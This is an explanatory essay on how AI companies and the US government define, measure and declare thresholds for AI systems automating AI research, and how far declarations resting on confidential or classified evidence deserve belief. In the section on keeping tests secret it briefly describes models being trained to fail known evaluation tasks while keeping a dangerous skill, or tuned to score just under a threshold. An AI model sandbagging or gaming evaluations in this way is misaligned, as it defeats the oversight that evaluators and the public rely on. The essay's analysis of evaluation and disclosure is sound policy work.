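# Declaring AI research automation thresholds on confidential or classified evidence

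## Research automation thresholds and the evidence behind them

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable. Researchers propose ideas for new models, write the code that trains them, run experiments, work out why an experiment failed and decide what to try next. Automating AI research means handing this work to AI systems, which can happen by degrees. At one end, a researcher asks a model to write and debug code but still makes the decisions. At the other end is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step. Fortune (2026) reported that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in June 2026 that their company was moving toward recursive self-improvement but had not reached it.

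A research automation threshold is a level of AI capability, defined in advance by a company or government, at which AI systems can do AI research or greatly speed it up. A finding is a judgement that AI systems have or have not crossed the threshold, and a declaration is the public announcement of a finding. The company that builds the models holds most of the evidence for a finding, and a government may come to hold some of it. Neither is keen to publish it, so people who hear a declaration have to decide whether to believe it without seeing much of the evidence.

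Companies want a threshold because faster AI research could bring other dangers sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) singles out AI research for monitoring because acceleration there could make the other threats on the company's list, such as biological weapons, develop very quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) raises a related concern that new risks might emerge faster than the company's oversight could identify them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses more on theft, since a thief with enough chips could use a model that can automate AI research to quickly build far more powerful ones. The precautions are slow and costly, so a company that had not fixed the threshold in advance could keep deciding that it did not need them yet.

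Governments have their own interest in knowing when this threshold is crossed. Anthropic's definition refers to threats to international security and sudden shifts in the global balance of power, and a state needs warning to respond to either.

### How three companies draw the line

The three frameworks differ in what they measure and in what the company must do if a threshold is crossed. The table gives the levels in Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026), OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025) and Google's version 3.1 (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

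| Company and level | What has to be true | What the company plans or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or AI progress has doubled its pace, probably because of automated AI research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, risk reports with outside review |
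| OpenAI: High | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists; or a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
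| Google: acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3 |
| Google: automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4 |

Google's security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement. At the Critical level, an improvement of that size would take about four weeks.

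In Anthropic's doubling test, doubling means making two ordinary years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year the company triples both the computing power (compute) it trains with and its efficiency at turning compute into capability. These gains multiply, so effective scale grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A company that had doubled its pace would achieve the 81-fold increase in a single year. The new pace must be double both the pace the company would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration.

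Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling each researcher's output. Readers had interpreted an earlier version of the policy in both ways, and Anthropic (2026) explained in a note on its April revision that it meant the pace of progress. The two can differ because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may spend longer waiting for chips to become available.

The table mixes two kinds of test. The first is whether a model can replace a research team, which an outsider with access to the model could at least start to answer by setting it to work. The second is whether the pace of progress has doubled, which depends on how fast one company used to move, how fast it moves now, and how fast it would be moving if its staff had no AI to help them. Nobody can observe that last rate, even inside the company. Under its framework, Google may use its own rate of progress as evidence,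 alongside tests, because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into this research than it does. This is a sensible way to get a good answer, but it means the best evidence is internal from the start.

The capability tests also require judgement. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from a model that is already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

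### What the companies have found so far

Companies publish findings in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports on its models as a group. In the August 2026 report, it declared that its models did not meet the threshold and rated the overall risk from automated research as low. Claude wrote a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, according to a news item on Webull, an investment platform, and AI had made research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast.

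Anthropic held this view with less confidence than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company's most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Such tests are saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that a better model can hardly score higher. In February 2026 Anthropic had already conceded that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold, then under an older definition, was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, judged that Anthropic's risk report from that month did not adequately support its conclusion.

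The August report also had a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

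Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, again rated the risk as low. It placed the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers and described the acceleration of Anthropic's research as in line with current trends. Two months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

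On the same day, METR published the results of eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

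METR's measured trend is 1.9 times the earlier rate, just below the threshold of two, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data do not settle which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. Anthropic's policy requires that the pace has doubled and that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. On this reading, the whole 1.9 counts. If AI alone had to double the pace, only 80% of the extra 0.9 would count, giving a figure of about 1.7, well short of two.

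The other route to the threshold, full replacement of the research staff, looks further off. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, and its system card summarizes outside testing. In that summary, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

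OpenAI, by contrast, has declared that one of its models crossed a threshold. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. In September 2026 its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, improved on them but fell short of the indicative threshold for High on a test of research debugging, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that on November 17 the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High, while the accompanying GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the tests behind the rating.

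OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so the thresholds don't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic. OpenAI's High level describes a good assistant for every researcher, and a company whose models write most of its code would probably meet it. Anthropic's single threshold is closer to OpenAI's Critical level, but it requires research to move at twice the pace, while OpenAI requires five times.

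Google has promised less about declarations. If a model reaches one of Google's critical levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities, and it may consider telling other outside organisations. The framework's section on disclosures does not commit Google to telling the public.

### The evidence behind a finding

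No single measurement settles whether a company has crossed a research automation threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, in its work at Anthropic, METR drew on internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys and about fifteen interviews. These kinds of evidence differ considerably in how much they reveal about the threshold and how thoroughly an outsider could check them.

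**Staff surveys and interviews** draw on researchers' knowledge of where AI saves them time and where it does not. Their answers are sensitive because explaining what slows a project down reveals details of the project. Outsiders cannot repeat the survey unless the company gives them access to its staff, and even then the results depend on employees estimating how they would have done without tools they now use every day.

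**Internal task suites** are sets of research problems on which a company scores its models. Outsiders have uneven access to them, as OpenAI's suite shows. One part consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 out of 41. Another part asks the model to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. Nobody outside the company can run either test, and publishing them would expose its research code and chip designs.

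Other parts use public material. One draws 72 problems from machine-learning competitions. Another gives the model a single high-end chip and asks it to speed up the training of a small language model; the best human solution cuts the training time by about 72%. Outsiders can set tasks like this themselves, and METR relied heavily on a similar one when it judged Mythos 5.2. But such tasks are some way from the work that matters most. OpenAI points out that success at this small scale does not show that a model can design and run the largest training runs.

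Self-improvement has received little outside scrutiny. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, it was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model.

**Records of how staff use models.** Favaro and Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. A company can easily publish such figures, but outsiders have difficulty verifying them because the underlying logs contain the code and experiments themselves. Readers can also easily mistake the figures for measures of research progress. Two months after the eightfold figure appeared, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up less than twofold. Code is an input to research, and producing more of it does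 not increase discoveries proportionately.

**Trends in capability and algorithmic efficiency.** Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Measuring it directly requires knowing how much compute went into each model and which changes in method helped, information that rivals would value highly. METR's main estimate instead uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Outsiders can build a similar index from the public scores of released models, but they can't see scores for unreleased ones.

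METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under reasonable changes to the analysis, and it is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower number. The figures for Anthropic's older models may understate how good they were, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would mean that part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact.

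**Compute spending.** A company that buys far more chips will progress faster even if AI does none of the research, so a finding that automation sped up progress has to rule out this explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not account for Anthropic's acceleration. Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's total computing power from its chip purchases and data centres, but they cannot see how the company divides it among training, experiments and serving customers. A competitor who knew this division could infer a good deal about the size and timing of the next model.

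Access to all this evidence does not produce certainty. Much of the evidence that Anthropic did not publish had more than one plausible interpretation, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

### Proprietary and classified evidence

All the evidence described so far is proprietary. The company withholds it as commercially or security sensitive but could release it without government approval, though contracts with partners may impose some limits. Disclosure would reduce the company's lead and might help people who want to steal or misuse its models. Anthropic gave METR a further reason for its redactions, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related, and readers cannot easily tell how much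 each consideration mattered.

Classified evidence is information that a state restricts by law to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. A government official imposes the restriction, and only the government can lift it. Someone who publishes the material without permission risks prison, whereas an employee who leaks proprietary evidence more often faces dismissal or a lawsuit. The state also has different reasons for secrecy, since disclosure could expose its intelligence sources, its weapons knowledge or the gaps in its defences. It is therefore fair to ask a company why it chose to withhold proprietary evidence, but a company has no choice about withholding classified evidence, even if publication would vindicate it.

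Evidence about a company's model can go from being confidential to being classified when a government tests the model. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. OpenAI is studying nuclear and radiological risk and plans to address it in consultation with US government bodies, taking into account "the complexity of classified information handling".

Suppose government weapons scientists question a company's new model about bomb design. The company would ordinarily own a log of the model's answers. But the scientists can grade those answers only against secret knowledge, and a graded transcript shows which ones are correct. The government would classify the transcript and perhaps the overall score, so company staff without clearances could not read the government's record of what their own model wrote.

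The results of a research automation test could likewise be classified if officials used secret material in it, for example to see whether a model can do the work of a weapons laboratory. Anthropic's threshold covers weapons development as well as AI in principle, but the company currently evaluates only AI research. Governments already see models early. OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before launch and, at the government's request, first released it only to a small group of partners. Such a preview does not classify anything by itself. But once officials test a model against secret material, the company needs the state's permission to publish the officials' results, though it can still publish its own task scores and usage records.

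## Secret evidence, secret tests and secret findings

A company or government that tests a model can withhold the evidence, the test or the finding, and outsiders lose something different in each case. The evidence includes scores, logs and interviews. The test is a definition of the ability being measured and a pass mark.

| Evidence | Test | Finding | What an outsider can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
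| Public | Public | Public | Whether the evidence meets the test |
| Secret | Public | Public | What the claim means and whether it fits other public facts, but not whether the evidence supports it |
| Public | Secret | Public | How capable the model looks, but not whether it met the official standard |
| Secret | Secret | Public | Only whether the testers seem to apply their label consistently |
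| Public | Public | Secret | Whether the evidence meets the test, but not what the testers concluded |
| Secret | Public | Secret | Which question the testers asked; the answer is guesswork |
| Public | Secret | Secret | How capable the model looks, and nothing about the official judgement |
| Secret | Secret | Secret | Nothing; outsiders may not know that anyone made a finding |

Most company declarations about research automation belong in the second row. Anthropic, for example, publishes its threshold and its finding but withholds most of its data. Its August report claimed that the pace of research had less than doubled. Readers could not check the estimate behind that claim, but they knew what would count against it, such as later evidence that the pace of new models had doubled by that summer.

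Suppose a government announces that a model has crossed its research automation threshold but keeps the threshold secret. "Crossed" could mean that the model is a good assistant, which is roughly OpenAI's High level, or that it could replace a company's whole research staff. These call for very different responses. Publishing the model's scores would not help much, because a reader who learns that it scored 78% does not know whether the pass mark was 50% or 95%. Later events could not show that the announcement was mistaken either, since nobody outside knows what it ruled out. Outsiders could only look for inconsistency, such as officials giving the label to one model but not to a plainly stronger one.

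A finding can also stay secret when the test is public. Google has published its thresholds but has not promised to tell the public when a model reaches one. If Google announces nothing, it could be that no model has reached a threshold, or that one has and Google has told only the authorities. Outsiders might look for a sudden tightening of security, but companies tighten security for many reasons.

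"Public test" in the table means that the definition and pass mark are public. The individual tasks can still be secret. In OpenAI's debugging test, for example, nobody outside the company can see the bugs, but readers know roughly how hard they are and how many the model fixed.

### The American framework of 2026

The US government's framework for reviewing AI models before release is a recent case of a state running classified tests on commercial AI models. The framework covers hacking ability, not research automation. A model could be excellent at hacking and poor at research, so a judgement under the framework would not show whether a research automation threshold had been crossed. The disputes over the framework have been about which parts need to be secret.

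The framework began with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify. The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model, and help officials choose those partners.

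The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the pass mark was classified as well. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not require them to tell the public which models are covered. Officials could therefore keep the evidence, the test and the finding all secret. While a model is under review, the public would be in the bottom row of the table. Once the developer releases it, outsiders can test its hacking skills, but they still learn nothing about the official judgement.

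The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tested models and published results. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies, but it was unclear what the center could share with the public.

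The pause was partial. In July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and rated its overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. The same month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compared another Chinese model with American ones. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading US models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while neither Chinese model achieved any.

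If a testing body publishes reports on only some models, a missing report could mean that it did not test the model, found nothing interesting, or found something alarming. Omissions within a report are just as hard to interpret. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models had reportedly left out findings on propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI plan had told CAISI to research these subjects and publish "as appropriate".

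Republican Senator Ted Budd also objected. In a June letter, published in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted the NSA's role in testing. He argued that open results help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

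### A finished framework that nobody could read

The White House said on August 3 that officials had completed the framework by the deadline, but did not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official told Axios that although the framework was unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the official also would not say how the government would disclose results, so it was still unclear whether findings would be public.

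Some of the contents leaked after a White House meeting with companies the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes models with downloadable weights. If this account is right, even the companies that have read the framework may not know exactly which models it covers, unless officials have also shown them the classified pass mark.

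In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators, including Gillibrand, Schiff and Warner, asked for an unclassified answer to nine questions within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". The letter was partly a response to the Commerce Department's June directive against Anthropic's models. The senators asked what standards officials would use to judge a model dangerous, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could submit technical evidence in its defence. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated way around a model's safeguards from a capability that posed an unacceptable risk.

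An annex suits this problem because it makes officials separate public material from secret material. They can put the definition, procedure and finding in the open answer and keep the test tasks and raw results in the annex. Members of Congress can then read both and judge whether the open answer fairly reflects the annex. The public still has to take the annex on trust, but it knows which claim the annex is supposed to support.

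Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. On August 7 it asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the scheme, along with similar records on a new clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for the benchmark. It sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) accepts that the order classifies the benchmarking method but argues that it does not classify the framework.

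The White House science office responded with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except the names of two senior officials who took part in the discussions. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, refused to release any part of the 30 further records it had found. It refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

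The government did have to supply an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from May, which the government cited as its record of the scheme's legal authority;
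- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, identifying trusted partners who could use a covered model before release.

Readers can check a few things even from a bare index. The framework's date is consistent with the White House's statement that officials met the deadline. The messages about trusted partners start on June 25, one day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. If the index describes these messages accurately, officials were treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they finished the framework. Outsiders learned of this apparent finding from the index, without being allowed to read the documents it lists.

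The index also makes it unclear whether the framework is classified. The government withheld the seven pages partly under the national security exemption, which applies to classified information, but in August an official had talked about the framework as unclassified. The document may repeat the classified pass mark, or officials may have classified it later. But the government also concluded that it could not separate out any passage for release, which is hard to reconcile with the August remark.

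### The case for keeping a test secret

One argument for secrecy is that a published test soon stops working. Developers train models on text from the internet, so if the tasks and their solutions are online, a model can memorise them and score higher without becoming more capable. A developer might also deliberately train on similar tasks. If a high score would bring unwelcome scrutiny, a company may instead be tempted to train its model to fail the known tasks while keeping the dangerous skill, or to release a version that scores just under the threshold.

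This applies to research automation too. OpenAI takes some of its research tasks from public machine-learning competitions, and a model may have seen the winning solutions. Even Anthropic's pace-of-progress test could be affected, because METR's estimate of the pace relies on an index of benchmark scores. This is a good reason to keep new tasks private. There is much less reason to hide the threshold's definition, because memorisation would not enable a model to replace every researcher at a company.

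Secrecy also protects a test only if the tasks are hidden from whoever has a motive to game it. A company that writes the test, holds the tasks and scores its own model can still tune the model to those tasks, even if the public never sees them. The argument for secrecy is much stronger when a government or an independent evaluator keeps its tasks from the developer, as the NSA might under the American framework.

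The other main argument is that a test can help an adversary. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that detailed tests of offensive hacking could show attackers how to evaluate or improve their own systems. An adversary can use the tasks to train a hostile model, and the pass mark reveals what level of skill worries the government's experts.

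That is a good reason for withholding the tasks, but governments have published results without them. Britain's AISI describes its hacking tests as narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and long attacks on simulated networks, and it publishes how particular models perform. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes reported that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Readers can understand this finding without learning how to carry out an attack. The public description also showed that one of the simulated attacks involved no active defenders, which made it easier than a real one, and The Decoder reported this limitation.

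With research automation, the roadmap argument applies to different parts. The definitions reveal little, and three companies have already published theirs. Publishing the tasks would help competitors more than criminals. The finding is probably more sensitive than one about hacking. If a company or government declared that a model could do most of the work of AI research, thieves would know which model to steal and rival governments would know they were falling behind. OpenAI published its High finding for GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, but High is a fairly modest level. A company or government might hesitate much longer before announcing a model that could replace its research staff, which is the finding other governments would most need to know about.

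The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) mentions another defence of the American secrecy, which is that the framework is still evolving. This defence is weak because Anthropic and Google also revise their policies, now at versions 3.4 and 3.1, and publish the revisions. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the outlet that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

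### Rules that outsiders cannot contest

Critics of the framework mostly accept that some of it should stay secret. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups (2026) conceded that the government might need to withhold some portions, but they wanted the standards, requirements and structure released. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, so the complaint did not come only from the administration's opponents.

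They object partly because nobody can challenge a rule they have not read. A company that thinks officials misjudged its model cannot show that they departed from the standard. Campus Technology notes that customers do not know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing or how one model compares with another. Secret rules also make it hard for outsiders to tell favouritism from an honest decision. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Democratic-aligned think tank Center for American Progress, gives a hypothetical example in which a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

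The record on research automation suggests that this objection applies just as strongly here. Because the thresholds were public, the ambiguity in Anthropic's definition was noticed and the company clarified it, METR could assess Anthropic's models against a published text, and critics could object that OpenAI's Critical level was vague. This happened even though most of the evidence was secret. If the thresholds had been secret too, the ambiguity would probably have remained, and the companies could have resolved it privately in whichever way suited them.

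The coalition's other objection is that secret rules favour the companies that have seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those that attended the August meeting. These companies can plan a release around a 30-day review, and three of them had a chance to shape the draft.

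For now, the disadvantage to everyone else may be modest. The framework excludes open models, and sources told Axios that it would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. A small company loses little by not seeing rules that do not apply to it. The disadvantage grows when its models improve and it cannot tell how close they are to the threshold or what it should have been preparing.

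A secret government threshold for research automation would give the leading companies a bigger advantage. Officials can test hacking ability with little more than access to the model, so they can keep the tasks from its developer. But to measure the pace of a company's research, they would have to ask for its compute records, staffing figures and internal scores, and those requests would reveal much of what the test measured. The companies closest to the threshold would therefore learn a good deal about it even if it were tightly classified, while smaller developers, legislators and the public would not.

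## When a claim resting on withheld evidence deserves belief

People often accept conclusions from evidence they have not seen. A patient may believe a diagnosis without being able to read the scan. The argument for believing a declaration about research automation has four premises:

1. The declarer has seen good evidence.
2. The declarer can judge that evidence.
3. The declarer would not declare falsely.
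4. The declarer has a sound reason to withhold the evidence.

People normally suspect that a declarer that hides its evidence has weak evidence. A sound reason for secrecy weakens that suspicion, but it does not make the finding more likely to be right, as good evidence, competence and honesty do.

Doubts about a declaration add up. A listener who is 90% sure that the evidence is good, 90% sure that the declarer can judge it and 90% sure that the declarer is honest should be only about 73% sure of all three, if these are independent. If any of the three is false, the finding may still be true, but the declaration is a poor reason to believe it.

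### Testing the premises

Secret evidence can be faulty or inconclusive. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded from faulty classified intelligence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An AI company has by far the best view of its own research automation, but even that view is unclear. METR had Anthropic's internal data and still could not determine whether the pace of progress had doubled.

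A government would usually know less than the developer. Officials who test a finished model for 30 days can find out whether it does research tasks well, but not how fast its developer's research was progressing a year earlier. If they announced that the pace of research had doubled without having seen the company's compute and staffing records, nobody should put much weight on the announcement, even if they were honest. Anyone who declares a threshold crossed can list the kinds of evidence they examined without publishing the evidence itself, so listeners can reasonably expect at least such a list.

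METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report suggests that judging evidence is a separate skill from collecting it. A company's researchers know the work best, but they are assessing their own employer. Government scientists are more detached, but few have run a large training project. Precise thresholds help both groups, because it is easier to judge whether an improvement took a fifth of the usual time than whether a model is a superhuman research scientist.

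A declarer can mislead people with true statements as well as with lies. Anthropic's public wording about its speed-up was consistent with its private estimate of just under two, but someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3. Honesty is easier to count on when a false or misleading statement is likely to be exposed, for example because many employees know the truth or because an outsider has read the private version.

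A useful test of the reason for secrecy is whether the declarer would have withheld the same material if it had supported the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's debugging problems pass easily, since they contain the company's research code whatever score the model gets. Withholding a summary figure is harder to justify. Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up contains no code or method, although competitors might learn from it how far ahead the company is.

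The public seems to draw a similar distinction. In the experiment in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, respondents read different government justifications for negotiating in secret. They generally disliked secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely than when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

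### How far a declaration should move a listener

Under Bayes' rule, how much a declaration should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the declarer is to make it if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models have crossed a research automation threshold, and that the company would announce a crossing 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. An independent reviewer then examines the withheld evidence and endorses 90% of true announcements and 30% of false ones. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 imaginary cases.

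| What the listener has learned | Cases where the models crossed | Cases where they did not | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The company announces a crossing | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| An independent reviewer endorses the announcement | 144 | 48 | 75% |
| An independent reviewer declines to endorse it | 16 | 112 | 12.5% |
| A reviewer who merely repeats the company endorses it | 160 | 160 | 50% |

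The same calculation is quicker with odds. The listener starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the threshold has been crossed. The company is four times as likely to announce a true crossing as a false one, so the odds become even. The reviewer is three times as likely to endorse a true announcement as a false one, so the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

A reviewer who only repeats the company endorses all 320 announcements, true and false alike, so the endorsement adds nothing and the listener should stay at 50%. If the listener thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be independent or repeating the company, their confidence should be about 59%. It is easy to mistake repetition for independent support. Psychologists have found that people believe a claim more when several sources support it, and that the increase is just as large when all those sources rely on the same original one.

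A reviewer may also be only partly independent. METR did its own analysis of Anthropic's progress, but much of the data came from Anthropic, so an error in the data could mislead both organisations. Suppose shared data raised the imaginary reviewer's rate of endorsing false announcements from 30% to 60%. An endorsement would then raise the listener's confidence only from 50% to 60%, and most of the benefit of the review would be lost.

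In this example, a reviewer's refusal to endorse the claim changes the listener's belief more than an endorsement does. This holds only if the reviewer was free to publish, because otherwise the reviewer may be silent because the company vetoed the report.

Prior belief matters too. A sceptic who initially gives the claim a 5% chance of being true should move to about 17% after the announcement and 39% after the independent endorsement. Someone who begins at 50% should move to 80% and then 92%. The two could agree on how reliable the company and the reviewer are and still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

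These rates are all invented, because companies have announced too few threshold crossings for anyone to measure how often such announcements are true. But a listener who finds a declaration convincing must be assuming something about these rates, and it helps to know what that assumption is.

### Cheap talk and silence

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such a message can carry when the speaker and the listener want different things.

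Suppose a company's research automation is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The government cannot see the level but wants to set precautions that match it, while the company wants precautions 0.1 lower. If the government believed exact figures, a company at 0.6 would report 0.5. The government would expect this and adjust upwards, the company would then report an even lower figure, and the government would soon be unable to learn anything from exact figures.

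The government can still believe a vaguer message. In the most informative outcome that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows here, the company reports only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.7. The government then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A company at exactly 0.7 would like precautions of 0.6, which is halfway between these two levels, so it does not mind which message it sends. Companies below 0.7 prefer to report "low" and those above it prefer to report "high", so none has a reason to lie.

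"Low" therefore covers 70% of the scale, including levels that most people would call fairly high. The dividing line rises as the two sides' interests move further apart. If the company wants precautions at least 0.25 below the true level, it would always report "low", so the government would learn nothing from the report.

Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can burden the company that declares it. When OpenAI rates a model High, its framework calls for stronger security controls, which cost money and slow people down. A company that says its model has not crossed the threshold avoids these burdens. It may suffer later if the declaration is wrong, but only if someone finds out.

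Silence can also carry information. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods and cannot fake the proof, but may stay silent. They found that buyers should treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose five companies each hold evidence that their models have not crossed a threshold, with one company at each grade from 1 (very weak) to 5 (conclusive). The company with grade 5 evidence publishes, because readers otherwise couldn't distinguish it from the rest. Readers now know that a silent company has grade 4 evidence at best, so the company with grade 4 publishes too. The same reasoning applies to grades 3 and 2, until only the company with grade 1 evidence stays silent and readers know its evidence is very weak.

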